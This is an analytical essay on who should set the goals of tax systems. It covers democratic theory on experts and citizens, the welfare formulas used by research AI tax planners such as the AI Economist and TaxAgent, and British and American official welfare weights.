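Opinions about tax look much as Lindblom would expect. Mökander and Schroeder quote Steinmo's own observation that citizens want higher public spending and lower taxes. Bartels found that people who wanted to spend more on government programmes were, other things being equal, more likely to support tax cuts. Each is a reasonable goal, but people may not notice that the two conflict until somebody shows them a budget.

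The estate tax involves a conflict between two ideas of fairness. In Stantcheva's survey, 73 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats thought it fair for wealthy parents to pass on tax-free what they had worked hard for. Many people also think it unfair that some children start life with far more than others. A person can comfortably hold both views until asked to choose between them. Stantcheva found that support for the tax depended on how people resolved this conflict, and that their answers about each view separately were not enough to explain their position. Brennan also objects that nobody can choose sensibly between, say, growth and the environment without knowing how much of one they would have to give up for the other.

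Christiano's definition of an aim partly answers this. Ivanković quotes him as including "all the non-instrumental values and the trade-offs between those values". Citizens would then choose how much growth to give up for a narrower income gap, rather than just say they like both. But they can't do that until an economist has estimated the trade-off, so they need expert advice before choosing ends as well as after.

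In the account the philosopher Philip Kitcher gives in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), as Prijić-Samaržija describes it, citizens and experts go through repeated rounds of discussion in which citizens learn from those who know more and adjust their views. For a tax system, that would mean choosing a provisional goal, looking at the policies it produces and then revising the goal. This process is slower than a vote on principles, and citizens cannot finish their part before the experts begin.

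### Keeping experts faithful to the public's aims

Once citizens have chosen the goals, other people carry them out, and may do so badly or with other purposes in mind. Prijić-Samaržija sets out four safeguards from Christiano's 2012 essay. In the first, which Christiano calls solidarity, citizens rely on experts who share their political and moral outlook, as a union member might rely on the union's economist. Another is overlapping understanding. An economist can explain a tax model to a policy analyst, the analyst can explain most of it to a politician or a specialist journalist, and they can explain the main points to the public. Each person in the chain knows enough to catch some of the previous person's errors and dishonesty.

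Competition also helps, because experts with other political loyalties will look for the evidence that the government's advisers ignored. Experts who fail or mislead the public should face sanctions, such as losing their reputation or their post.

Brennan thinks citizens could not tell when to apply the sanctions. He compares the proposal to a yacht whose owner picks the destination and leaves the sailing to a captain. The owner can see whether the yacht has arrived in Bermuda, but voters who elect a party to reduce unemployment, and then see unemployment double, can't tell whether the party failed or prevented something worse. A tax system would raise the same problem. If the Gini coefficient rose from 0.31 to 0.33 in its first four years, a recession might be responsible, and without the system the figure might have been 0.35.

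Prijić-Samaržija answers that trust in experts need not be blind. Citizens can have evidence about the experts' record, about the institutions that would expose a lie, and about whether Christiano's safeguards are working. She calls the experts' resulting authority derivative, because it depends on citizens' own reasons for trusting them. Brennan had already objected that if citizens were good at sorting through expert evaluations, they wouldn't need the division of labour. That goes too far, because checking whether a forecast came true takes much less knowledge than making one. A tax authority could publish its forecast before every change, and an independent office could later compare it with the result. The comparison wouldn't show what would have happened without the change, but repeated failures would be hard to explain away.

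Automation eases the problem in one way and worsens it in another. A program has no career or party and follows its formula literally, so a disloyal aim is more likely to enter when somebody writes the formula or prepares the data. But even the program's engineers may be unable to explain why it chose one tax rate over another. Competing experts could partly make up for this by running the system with different assumptions, provided the government lets them. The French family benefits agency's resistance to releasing its code suggests that such permission can't be taken for granted.

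### Value judgments inside expert advice

Even an honest expert brings in values. Stantcheva's paper contains a formula for the best top tax rate that helps to show where. If one leaves out government waste and any effect that top earners have on other people's incomes, it becomes

*t* = (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *a* × *e*).

Here *t* is the tax rate, and *g* is a welfare weight, which is how much an extra dollar for top earners counts compared with an extra dollar for the average person. *a* describes how incomes are spread out at the top, and *e* measures how strongly top earners respond to tax. If they keep 1 per cent more of each extra dollar, the income they report rises by *e* per cent.

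When citizens choose *g* and economists estimate *a* and *e*, the choice of estimate can change the tax rate as much as a different *g* would. Suppose that *a* is 2 and citizens give no weight to extra income for top earners. The best rate is 67 per cent if *e* is 0.25 and 50 per cent if *e* is 0.5. If the research supports any value of *e* between those two, an adviser who privately thinks that 67 per cent is unfair can recommend 0.5 and get a rate of 50 per cent. The rate would be the same if citizens had chosen a weight of one half and *e* were 0.25, but the adviser can get it without changing the weight they chose.

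Even an honest adviser has to decide how much evidence to require before warning that a tax does harm, and the answer depends partly on whether it seems worse to lose jobs or to leave poor families without the revenue. The adviser also has to decide whether to treat income hidden from the tax office as a fixed response or as something better enforcement could reduce. According to Prijić-Samaržija, critics of expert rule, including Kitcher, worry that experts' social position makes their opinions a poor guide to the general interest.

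The best reply is that advisers can publish the range for *e* and the policy that follows from each end of it, so that the public can see how much depends on the choice. Where the range is wide, picking a number within it is partly a decision about which mistake to risk, and citizens have as good a claim to make that decision as they have to choose *g*. The formula also gives some reason to ask about ends separately. A person who says that the top rate should be 50 per cent might hold either of two views about fairness, and only asking about *g* would show which.

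Economists can be useful without deciding what is fair. The Tax Policy Center's *And Equal Tax Justice for All* argues that they can often identify approaches that meet the public's demand for equity more consistently, even where they can't say which answer is right.

### Whoever words the question can influence the answer

If the public were voting on whether to replace policy C from the earlier table with policy B, an official could truthfully say either that the poorest third of households would gain 3,000 a year or that two-thirds of households would lose at least 7,000. The result might well depend on which statement appeared on the ballot.

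Ivanković draws on Jamie Kelly's *Framing Democracy* (2012) to discuss this problem. A framing effect occurs when people decide differently because the same choice is worded differently. In one of Kelly's examples, a legislator can propose to raise taxes by 2 per cent over last year, or to maintain the previous year's 2 per cent rate of increase. Kelly expects the second wording to win more support, because people like things to stay as they are. The order of business matters too. Ivanković recalls the long open meetings of student occupations, where organisers often put the issues they thought important first, before everyone was tired.

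Christiano relies on experts to make up for citizens' lack of time, but this doesn't address framing, which affects how people express their values in the first place. Stantcheva's videos show how much framing could matter for taxes. Her redistribution video took no position on the right level of tax, but it included the argument that a dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one. A government that wanted a high weight on equality could influence citizens without lying, by showing them that video and leaving out the one about economic costs.

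Every question has to be worded somehow, so it makes sense to show people several wordings. Ivanković cites experiments by James Druckman in which framing effects shrank when people saw competing frames and then discussed them. Ivanković also wants specialists in these biases to help design public debates, subject to the same competition and sanctions as other experts. That seems reasonable if the specialists don't work for the office whose policy is under discussion. Reassuringly, people didn't just adopt the view each of Stantcheva's videos favored. The efficiency video changed their beliefs about work and evasion but left their policy views about the same.

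### A goal that everyone accepts may decide nothing

Politicians have a reason to keep aims vague. In Christiano's scheme, citizens mostly choose between packages of aims that parties put together. Ivanković notes that a party looking for votes will try to make its programme seem compatible with as many values as possible, so the packages will tend to become broader and vaguer. An aim such as "a fairer tax system" would suit almost everyone. Legislatures can pass laws with aims that vague, but an optimising program can't generate proposals until its aims are specified as a formula.

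Citizens can give more definite instructions if they judge outcomes instead of slogans. If a group compares policies B and C and, after discussion, prefers B for the sake of the poorest third, an economist can learn something from that choice even if nobody in the group knows any algebra. A formula that counts an extra unit of income half as much for a person with twice the income selects C, as the earlier example showed. So does one that counts it a quarter as much, but one that counts it an eighth as much selects B. If officials use a formula of this type, they can infer from the group's preference that the weight has to fall quite steeply as income rises.

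One comparison gives only a range, and further comparisons would narrow it. Some people will prefer C however long they talk, so disagreement would remain and somebody would have to choose a rule for combining the answers. Still, a few dozen such judgments leave officials much less freedom than an instruction to make the system fairer.

### Lafont's objection to shortcuts

Most people will never sit through such a discussion, but the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) against leaving the question to a small group, whether of experts or of citizens chosen by lot. She thinks that citizens govern themselves only if they can see the reasons for the laws they must obey and can challenge them. In her view, asking people to accept whatever a better-informed group decides demands blind deference, which is objectionable even if the group usually gets things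 right.

Lafont argues that a mini-public does not escape this problem. Its members resemble the population at first, but they stop resembling it once they have heard the evidence and argued about it, as they were convened to do. A taxpayer who did not take part cannot know whether she would have ended up with the majority or the minority. If she disagrees with the result, the participation of people like her gives her little reason to defer to it.

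Prijić-Samaržija's account of derivative trust partly answers this, since the taxpayer may have good evidence that the procedure was fair and the information balanced. But the account works better for facts than for goals. A person can reasonably accept an economist's estimate of *e* without following the calculation, but it would be odd for her to accept that inequality matters more than she thought because 50 strangers came to think so, without hearing what persuaded them.

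Lafont would allow mini-publics to start a wider debate, but not to replace it. A mini-public could publish the comparisons it considered and the reasons on each side, and a legislature could then debate the goal and vote on it. Citizens who disagreed would have specific reasons to argue against and representatives they could vote out. Kasy's concern with power leads him to a compatible conclusion. He favours bodies chosen by lot, among other forms of democracy, but warns that if citizens are only consulted, their views tend to lose when they conflict with the interests of those who control the system.

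### The version that survives

Steinmo's claim is true if it means that most people can discuss what taxes are for. It doesn't follow that the opinions they now give in surveys are ready to go into a formula, or that they can choose a goal once and then leave it to the experts.

A more defensible version of the argument is that citizens with time and balanced information can judge between the outcomes of different policies, including how much of one aim to give up for another. Experts estimate those outcomes and publish the assumptions behind them. Citizens or their representatives make the final decision on the goal and reconsider it when the results come in. They don't have to understand how the system searches for a tax code or be able to write one, but this division of labour differs from the one Steinmo's remark suggests. The public should choose the welfare weight on top earners, even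 though it looks like a technical setting. Estimating how a tax affects employment is a job for economists, although many people have opinions about it.

This version takes more effort than the original because it requires meetings, repeated votes and officials willing to show their uncertainty. Whoever turns the public's judgments into numbers also still has some freedom. A government might decide that a small change in an allowance is not worth the effort. Skipping the process is harder to justify for the objective function of a whole tax system, where changing a single weight could move the top rate from 67 to 50 per cent.

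## AI systems that design taxes and the formulas they are given

Several research groups have built programs that search for the best tax schedule, and each group had to write a formula for "best" before the search could start. The programs work in simulated economies and do not set real taxes. But the researchers have published their formulas, so anyone can work out which policies score highest under them.

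A team from the software company Salesforce and Harvard University presented an early AI system for designing taxes, the AI Economist, in April 2020. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) reported that the system's taxes improved the balance between equality and productivity by 16 per cent compared with a standard method from tax economics. A revised version (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) appeared in the journal *Science Advances* in 2022.

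### Simulated workers and a simulated planner

The economy is a small grid on which four or ten simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house uses one unit of wood and one of stone, and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill, which the researchers fix at the start. Every action takes effort. A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a program called the planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets, in steps of five points from 0 to 100 per cent. Everyone faces the same rates and gets back an equal share of the revenue.

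The workers and the planner both learn by trial and error, the workers to earn more coins with less effort and the planner to raise its score. Each side keeps changing the problem for the other, which makes learning unstable. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then raised the maximum rate gradually. They also made the early rates almost random, so the workers learned to respond to many different schedules before the planner settled on one.

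The most skilled worker bought materials and built houses, while the others gathered and sold materials. High earners learned to shift income from one year to another to pay less tax, as some real taxpayers do. When the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled worker bought fewer materials and prices fell. The two least skilled workers then earned less, although their own incomes were below that bracket.

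### Total income times equality

One of the planner's two possible scores multiplies total income by a measure of equality based on the Gini coefficient. To calculate the Gini coefficient for *N* people, add up the gaps between every pair of incomes and divide by *N* times the total income:

Gini = (sum of the gaps between all pairs) / (*N* × total income).

If one person has everything, this gives (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is only 2/3 for three people but close to 1 for a large population. The AI Economist corrects for the size of the population, so that equality always runs from 0 to 1:

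equality = 1 − *N*/(*N* − 1) × Gini

score = total income × equality.

Suppose a country has three households and four possible tax policies. The policies would leave the households with the following yearly after-tax incomes, in thousands. The figures are invented, and these are not the policies from the earlier table.

| Policy | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Total | Gini | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
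| A | 10 | 30 | 110 | 150 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 35 | 75 | 130 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 75 |
| C | 18 | 20 | 22 | 60 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 56 |
| D | 22 | 30 | 48 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 74 |

For policy B, the gaps are 15, 40 and 55, which add up to 110. Dividing by 3 × 130 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.28. Multiplying that by 3/2 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an equality of 0.58. Multiplying the unrounded equality by 130 gives 75.

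A government would choose A if it wanted the largest total income, B if it used the AI Economist's score, C if it wanted the lowest Gini coefficient, and D if it cared most about the poorest household. Policy C is another case of levelling down, since every household is poorer than under B.

With three households, the score is total income minus the gap between the richest and the poorest. For B, that is 130 − 55 = 75. Subtracting the gap cancels out the richest household's income and leaves twice the poorest household's income plus the middle household's, or 2 × 20 + 35 for B. In a move from D to B, the poorest household loses 2,000, which counts double, and the middle household gains 5,000, which counts once. The richest household gains 27,000, which doesn't count, and the score would still be 75 if that household had 750,000 under B instead of 75,000.

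In a larger population the weights fall in equal steps, from 2 for the poorest person to 0 for the richest. For four workers they are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. A top earner's work therefore raises the score only through the tax it yields and the business it brings to others. Because no weight is negative, the score can never favour a policy that makes everyone poorer, which is an advantage over the Gini coefficient alone. Ignoring the richest person's income is a defensible view of fairness, and the earlier tax formula also ignored top earners' income when citizens gave them a weight of zero. But few people would guess from the phrase "equality times productivity" that they were agreeing to this view.

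### A second score and a change of ranking

The other score is a weighted average of the workers' utility, or how well off each one is. Utility falls with effort and rises with coins, though each extra coin adds less than the one before. A worker with twice the income of another gets half the weight.

Weighted utility differs from the product because it includes effort. The product is the same whether someone works 20 hours a week or 80 to earn 30,000. With effort left out and the AI Economist's settings, B also comes first on weighted utility, with 17.3 against 16.4 for D. D would come first if everyone had to put in one more unit of effort under B than under D.

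Zheng and colleagues compared their planner's taxes with no taxes, a version of the 2018 US federal income tax, and the Saez tax. The Saez tax, named after the economist Emmanuel Saez, extends the earlier formula for the top rate to every income level. In a simple economy where 100 workers each make one decision and don't trade, Saez's assumptions hold, and the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes as his formula.

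In the trading economy with four workers, the planner beat the Saez tax by over 8 per cent on weighted utility and over 12 per cent on the product. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. The Saez formula needs a figure for how strongly people respond to taxes. To give the Saez tax a fair chance, the researchers tried many values and kept the one that scored best. That value was about 3, whereas the usual statistical estimate from the workers' incomes would have been 0.87. Much of the difference came from the way workers affected one another, which the Saez formula ignores.

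The choice of score also changed which existing tax looked better, even though the workers and the economy were the same. On weighted utility, the Saez tax always beat the US federal schedule. On the product, the federal schedule often beat the Saez tax, especially with ten workers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the planner's own success also depends on the score, and on workers having no responses beyond those in the simulation. Real taxpayers can emigrate, for example.

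With ten workers, the planner also set different tax schedules under the two scores, with lower rates overall under the product. In the four-worker economy, the planner taxed middle incomes at the highest rates. Zheng and colleagues admit that they cannot explain these schedules intuitively.

### Who chose the score, and why

Zheng and colleagues chose both scores themselves. They write that "the designer is free to choose any policy objective", which is true of the software but leaves open who the designer should be. They justify their concern about inequality with research that links large gaps to lost economic opportunity and poor health. But their score uses the Gini coefficient as a stand-in for both, so a tax that lowered the coefficient would score well even if it improved no one's health or prospects.

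Zheng and colleagues thank several economists for discussions in 2020, including Thomas Piketty and Stefanie Stantcheva, whose surveys appear above. They also tested a tax schedule on paid participants recruited online. The schedule did about as well as the Saez tax on the product of equality and productivity, and better on weighted utility. The participants earned money under the taxes, and the researchers judged the outcome using their own formulas.

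Two outside reviewers, a law professor and an AI specialist at the World Economic Forum, considered the ethical risks of publishing the later version. Zheng and colleagues call for widespread consultation about how realistic a simulation must be before governments use one, and leave including different societal values to future research. They also warn that someone could use a more powerful version to increase inequality and cite its results to avoid responsibility.

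A simple, fixed target is reasonable in a first test of a method. Researchers need a fixed target to tell whether a program has learned anything, and a simple one lets other groups compare their results. Those reasons would not justify keeping the target if a government adopted the program.

*ABIDES-Economist* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator from the bank J.P. Morgan that makes the designer's choice explicit by having them give each household a weight. Equal weights produce the utilitarian sum of everyone's well-being, while giving all the weight to the household with the least savings produces Rawls's priority for the worst off. The researchers chose weights that fall as savings rise, within an upper and a lower limit, so a well-paid household in debt counts for more than a low-paid one with small savings.

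### Better data with an arbitrary weight

Machine learning can improve the evidence behind a policy without helping to choose its goal. *Optimal taxation and insurance using machine learning* (Kasy, 2018) demonstrates this. Kasy's main example is the share of medical bills that insured patients should pay themselves, but he shows that choosing the top tax rate has the same structure. In both cases, a government must weigh a benefit to some people against its cost in public money, which depends on how people react.

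Suppose the insurer covers a share *t* of every bill. Kasy's formula for the gain in welfare from raising *t* slightly is

(*λ* − 1) × *m*(*t*) − *t* × *m*′(*t*).

Here *m*(*t*) is average medical spending at that level of cover, and *m*′(*t*) is how fast spending rises as cover becomes more generous. *λ* is the value of an extra dollar to a sick person compared with a dollar of the insurer's money. The first part of the formula is the benefit of moving money to the sick, and the second is the cost of the extra treatment they ask for.

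Kasy used data from an experiment that randomly assigned people to different levels of cover, and a learning method that estimates the whole curve *m* without assuming a particular shape. With *λ* set at 1.5, this method recommended that patients pay 18 per cent of their bills, while the conventional method recommended 50 per cent. Kasy estimated that using the conventional figure would cost the equivalent of 98 dollars per person.

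But both recommendations depend on setting *λ* to 1.5, which Kasy describes as an "(arbitrary) normative assumption". If *λ* were 1, the first part of the formula would be zero and the best policy would be no insurance at all, whatever the data showed about how much spending rises. Part of *λ* reflects people's own wish to avoid risk, which economists can study. The rest is a judgment about how much society should do for the sick, which a larger experiment on medical spending would not settle.

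### Language models as tax planners

More recent systems use large language models to play the workers and the planner. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates up to 100 workers, each with a short written biography and an income based on US census data. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success, and another is a teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. The planner reads past tax schedules and their scores, then proposes changes.

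The planner's final schedule scored 93 per cent above the current US federal rates. A Saez schedule scored 114 per cent above them, but the researchers found it by searching around the language model's solution. The scores are in utility points, so these percentages don't mean people were nearly twice as rich.

The score adds up each worker's utility divided by pre-tax income. Karten and colleagues explain that tax theorists have maximised utility rather than income since James Mirrlees's work in the 1970s, and that using a standard form lets them compare results with known solutions. Those are good reasons for a research team, but they concern continuity with earlier work and have little to do with what taxpayers would want.

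As written, the formula can also give a higher score when everyone becomes poorer, which hardly anyone would want. Suppose that utility is the square root of income and that there is no tax. A worker who earns 100 adds 10/100, or 0.1, to the score, while the same worker earning 25 would add 5/25, or 0.2. If everyone's income fell by three-quarters, the score would double. The AI Economist avoids this because its weights always add up to 1. A citizen who heard only that the planner "gives more weight to the poor" could not tell the two formulas apart.

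In one version of the simulation, workers who dislike their taxes lose a fixed amount of utility. The score treats the entrepreneur's resentment and the teacher's sense of civic duty as personal dissatisfaction or satisfaction. The planner can only try to keep them both content, whereas in a public discussion either could give reasons that might change the other's mind.

Karten and colleagues also let the simulated workers vote every year on who should set the taxes. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. In a society of 100, the winner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with the quality of the winner's policy. The researchers still judged the results by their own welfare formula, so the voters chose the planner but not the definition of success. Real voters might behave differently. Other researchers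 have trained a redistribution system on real people's votes.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) go further in leaving the goal to the machine. In *TaxAgent*, they simulated 50 households over ten years, gave the planner figures on incomes, wealth, productivity and equality, and told it to set taxes to "build a society that you consider best for society". They argue that a language model can draw on a broad understanding of human welfare and so avoid contentious calculations.

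Wang and colleagues used the same contentious formula, equality times productivity, to evaluate every tax system. On that score, TaxAgent did better in the long run than the Saez tax, the US schedule and an economy without taxes. But if the model had chosen policy D from the table as the best for society, the choice would have counted as a mistake, because D scores 74 and B scores 75. The score also left out effects that households would notice, such as inflation, which was around 8 per cent a year under TaxAgent and better controlled under the Saez tax.

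The researchers and the companies that trained the language models both set the goal in this experiment. The researchers chose the test, and the companies influenced the idea of a good society that the models applied. Neither consulted the taxpayers, which were also language models. A finance ministry that copied the instruction would let the model's supplier choose society's aims, and citizens would have difficulty finding out what those aims were.

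### Small changes to the formula

*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) also uses the product of equality and productivity to measure overall social welfare for a tax planner. One competing method tried to increase equality but made productivity much lower, so it scored worse on this measure, though someone who cares a great deal about equality might have preferred it.

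In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) simulate governments that compete to attract investment. Each government tries to maximise the logarithm of its output times 1 minus a Gini coefficient that covers both income and wealth. The researchers took the logarithm to keep the numbers small enough for stable calculation.

In the four-policy example, using the logarithm of total income changes the winner. Policy C scores 3.9, D scores 3.8, B scores 3.5 and A scores 2.8. A step taken for numerical convenience would lead a government to choose C, which leaves every household poorer than B does. The result also depends on the unit of money. If incomes are in tens of thousands instead of thousands, D comes first with 1.90, ahead of B with 1.84 and C with 1.71. Guo and colleagues were studying competition between governments, and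 their results may not be sensitive to this. But an engineer who made the same change in a real system could alter the country's idea of equality while believing the change was only technical.

As planners improve, the choice of goal has larger effects. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model a simulation of the US economy in which to test policies before choosing one, and compared its decisions with those of the same model without the simulation. When told to maximise gross domestic product, the model with the simulation chose generally lower and less progressive income taxes, and by 2025 the simulated economy was 8.89 per cent larger. When told to maximise social welfare, it chose higher and more progressive taxes. Welfare in the final year was 34.40 per cent higher, while hours worked fell by 12.39 per cent and gross domestic product by 11.11 per cent.

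Mi and colleagues conclude that the simulation helped the model make decisions that better matched the goals they had specified. But a carelessly chosen goal does more damage when such a tool works well. Without the simulation, the model's decisions advanced either goal less and so sacrificed less of everything else.

### What the scores leave out

If the richest and the poorest household under policy B changed places, the score would still be 75, because the formula does not identify which household has which income. Economists generally consider this a form of fairness, since nobody counts for more because of who they are. The score also ignores how people became rich or poor.

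In some runs of The AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues divided the grid with an impassable strip of water. One half had wood and stone, and the other had only stone. A worker could therefore be poor because of low skill or because they started on the side without wood. The planner set different taxes depending on which workers started on the better side, so it could compensate for some of the disadvantage. But its score treated both causes of poverty alike. The score did not measure whether workers started equally, so removing the barrier would raise it only if incomes changed as a result.

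Many voters also care how people earn their money. *Optimal income taxation theory and principles of fairness* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2017) reviews studies in which people object less to inequality that comes from effort or choice than from circumstances. Two workers may each earn 30,000, one in a short week at a high wage and the other in a long week at a low wage. A tax based on income has to treat them alike, and a score based on income cannot reflect any unfairness in this. The AI Economist's weighted utility does fall as hours rise, but it does not treat the longer hours as a reason why the second worker deserves more.

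The problem would grow if people let AI agents choose their working hours for them. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) tested five language models on such choices in 4,500 runs, giving them each option's hours, after-tax income, unmet need and fatigue. Some models tended to choose more work than the stated score called for, and others less. Tax officials who saw only the resulting incomes could not tell how much need or fatigue lay behind them. The models reliably ranked options by a score when they could see it, but their rankings matched it much less often when they were given only the formula. Governments that plan to write a goal into a language model's instructions would have to check that the model can apply it.

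The simulated economies also leave out most of what people mean by rights and equal standing. The AI Economist's planner has access to every worker's income and automatically pays everyone the same share of the revenue, so the simulation never needs intrusive checks on claimants. Zheng and colleagues did build in one right by requiring the same tax rates for everyone. They note that richer data could make individual rates possible, and say that this would need robust debate.

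Fleurbaey and Maniquet would object to blaming social welfare functions for all these omissions. A social welfare function is any rule that turns everyone's situation into a single score, and Fleurbaey and Maniquet show that it can include many ideas of fairness, from egalitarian to libertarian ones. Much depends on how it measures each person's well-being. They propose that an economist who wants to build such a function should make up to four ethical choices:

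1. Should the measure use people's own feelings of satisfaction, or principles of fairness that take account only of what they prefer?
2. If it uses principles of fairness, should the tax system reward talent, or reduce the inequality that comes from unequal skills?
3. If it reduces that inequality, should it put equal tax treatment of equally skilled people first, or compensation for those with less skill?
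4. If it puts compensation first, should it favour people who are willing to work long hours, or people who strongly dislike work?

This answer is convincing on effort and talent. It also gives a government something better to ask the public than which formula it prefers. Someone would have to explain the last two questions with examples, and people who agreed on the answers might still disagree about how strongly to apply them.

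The answer works less well for rights and standing. Fleurbaey and Maniquet's functions compare how much people work and how much they can consume, so a home visit that changes neither does not affect the score. A limit on such visits would still have to be a separate constraint.

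## Weights set by officials and the case for expert specification

The researchers who built AI tax planners had to decide how much a poor household's income should count compared with a rich one's. Some governments had already set this weight. British officials publish a formula for it, and American officials did until 2025. Government economists use these formulas to judge railways, housing schemes and regulations, but nobody has yet used one in an automated tax system. A government that needed an objective function quickly could copy its own formula, so it matters how officials chose the number in it.

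### The formula and the leaky bucket

The British formula appears in HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the manual that officials use to assess spending proposals. Each income group gets a welfare weight:

weight = (national median income / the group's median income)^*ε*

The exponent *ε*, the inequality aversion, determines how fast the weight falls as income rises. The Treasury sets it at 1.3. Officials first adjust incomes for household size and make-up, then multiply each group's gain or loss by its weight.

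Suppose the state takes £1,000 from a household with twice the median income and sends it to a household with half the median. The richer household's weight is 0.41, so its loss counts as about £406. The poorer household's weight is 2.46, so a gain of £165 balances that loss. The transfer is worthwhile if more than 16.5 per cent of the money reaches the poorer household, even if administration and reduced work use up the rest.

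For any two households, the share that must arrive is the poorer income divided by the richer one, raised to the power *ε*. Here one income is a quarter of the other, which gives these results:

| Inequality aversion | Weight at half the median | Weight at twice the median | Share that must arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 1.25 | 2.38 | 0.42 | 17.7% |
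| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 16.5% |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 0.38 | 14.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 6.3% |

An analyst who adds up pounds without weights is also making a choice about equality, because this is the same as using the top row, where a transfer fails if a single pound is lost.

The calculation works in reverse too. Someone who has never seen the formula might say that this transfer is acceptable as long as at least half the money arrives. That person's inequality aversion is 0.5. In general, if *q* is the smallest acceptable share and the richer household has *R* times the poorer one's income, then

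*ε* = ln(1/*q*) / ln(*R*).

This works only for transfers that are small compared with the households' incomes, because a large transfer would change the weights as it was made. Within that limit, the answer to an ordinary question gives the number that officials otherwise take from the economics literature.

### Where the British number comes from

HM Treasury describes 1.3 as an estimate of the elasticity of marginal utility of income, drawn from a review of international evidence. This elasticity is the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when a person's income rises by 1 per cent. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists two estimates of a closely related quantity. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell estimated 1.3 in 2008 by comparing the happiness reported by people with different incomes. Groom and Maddison combined several methods in 2018 and got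 1.5.

The same guidance then assumed a value of 1.0, for a different purpose. When officials compare benefits now with benefits in 30 years, they shrink the later ones by a yearly discount rate. One reason is that people in 30 years will probably be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them. The Treasury's formula was

*r* = *δ* + *μ* × *g* + *L*,

where *δ* is impatience (0.5 per cent), *g* is expected growth in consumption per person (2 per cent), *L* is an allowance for catastrophes (1 per cent) and *μ* is the elasticity. With *μ* at 1, the discount rate was 3.5 per cent. So the Treasury used 1.0 to compare a poorer generation with a richer one, and 1.3 to compare poorer and richer households alive today.

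The Treasury commissioned the economists Freeman and Groom to review the discount rate. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (June 2026) recommends using 1.25 both for the number that sets the weight on benefits to poorer households today and for the one that reduces the weight on benefits to later, richer generations. It gives 1 to 1.5 as the plausible range for each and proposes to harmonise them "for simplicity". A single number does simplify the guidance, but it ties two moral questions together. A minister who wanted to do much more for poor households today would have to raise the shared number, which would also reduce the weight on benefits to later generations. People don't seem to tie these questions together in their own views. In *Siblings, Not Triplets* (2009), Atkinson and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 people and found only weak correlations between their attitudes to risk,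 to inequality among people alive today and to inequality over time.

Under the review's terms of reference, Freeman and Groom had to consult the wider academic community. They sent 70 emails to economics, accounting and finance departments at research-intensive universities, asked three professional societies to circulate their survey, and held panels with academic experts. They also met observer groups from public bodies that use discount rates. They advertised the survey on social media and anyone could fill it in, but they aimed it mainly at academics. For the wider review of the Green Book in 2025, HM Treasury consulted regional, local and devolved governments, departments, transport bodies, think tanks, academics and consultancies, according to its *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026). Neither list includes a representative sample of taxpayers. Few taxpayers could have said much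 about *μ*, but most could have answered the question about the £1,000.

The government has since acted on much of the review. HM Treasury updated the Green Book on 28 October 2026 to change its approach to discounting. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reported that ministers had cut the headline discount rate to 3 per cent and accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The February 2026 edition used 1.3 to calculate the welfare weights. Changing this to 1.25 would make little difference, because the share that must arrive in the example would rise only from 16.5 to 17.7 per cent.

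### The American number and its withdrawal

The US government adopted welfare weights much later and dropped them quickly. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation for the president, issues Circular A-4, its instructions to agencies on how to compare a rule's costs and benefits. OMB published a draft revision on 6 April 2023 and, after public comment, the final text on 9 November. The revision encouraged agencies to use the British formula with an exponent of 1.4.

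OMB also took its number from published estimates. In 2005 the economist David Evans calculated a well-known estimate of the same size, an average of about 1.4 for 20 rich countries, from their income tax schedules. His method assumes that governments set taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of well-being, then finds the elasticity that would make this true. Such an estimate partly measures what past legislatures thought fair, so officials who use it to tell a legislature what is fair are partly citing old political decisions as evidence.

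OMB asked outside experts to review the draft, and they disagreed about the weights. Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University's law school, advised OMB to abandon them. In *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis*, Blomquist wanted the main estimates to use ordinary market values, with separate figures for each group so that decision-makers could see and weigh the effects. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, supported weights, saying they would correct "a clear empirical flaw" in existing practice. Xie reports in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that OMB kept the weights in the final version.

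According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), the revised Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. The 2003 version calls for agencies to describe who gains and who loses, but it has no formula for weighing one against the other.

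Many economists have disliked weights in regulation because they think taxes and benefits can redistribute money with less waste than, say, a safety rule for cars. On this view, regulators should look for the largest total benefit and leave redistribution to the tax system. Whatever its merits for car safety, this argument can't justify leaving weights out of a tax planner's formula, because the planner is designing the system that is supposed to do the redistributing.

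### What people answer when asked about the leak

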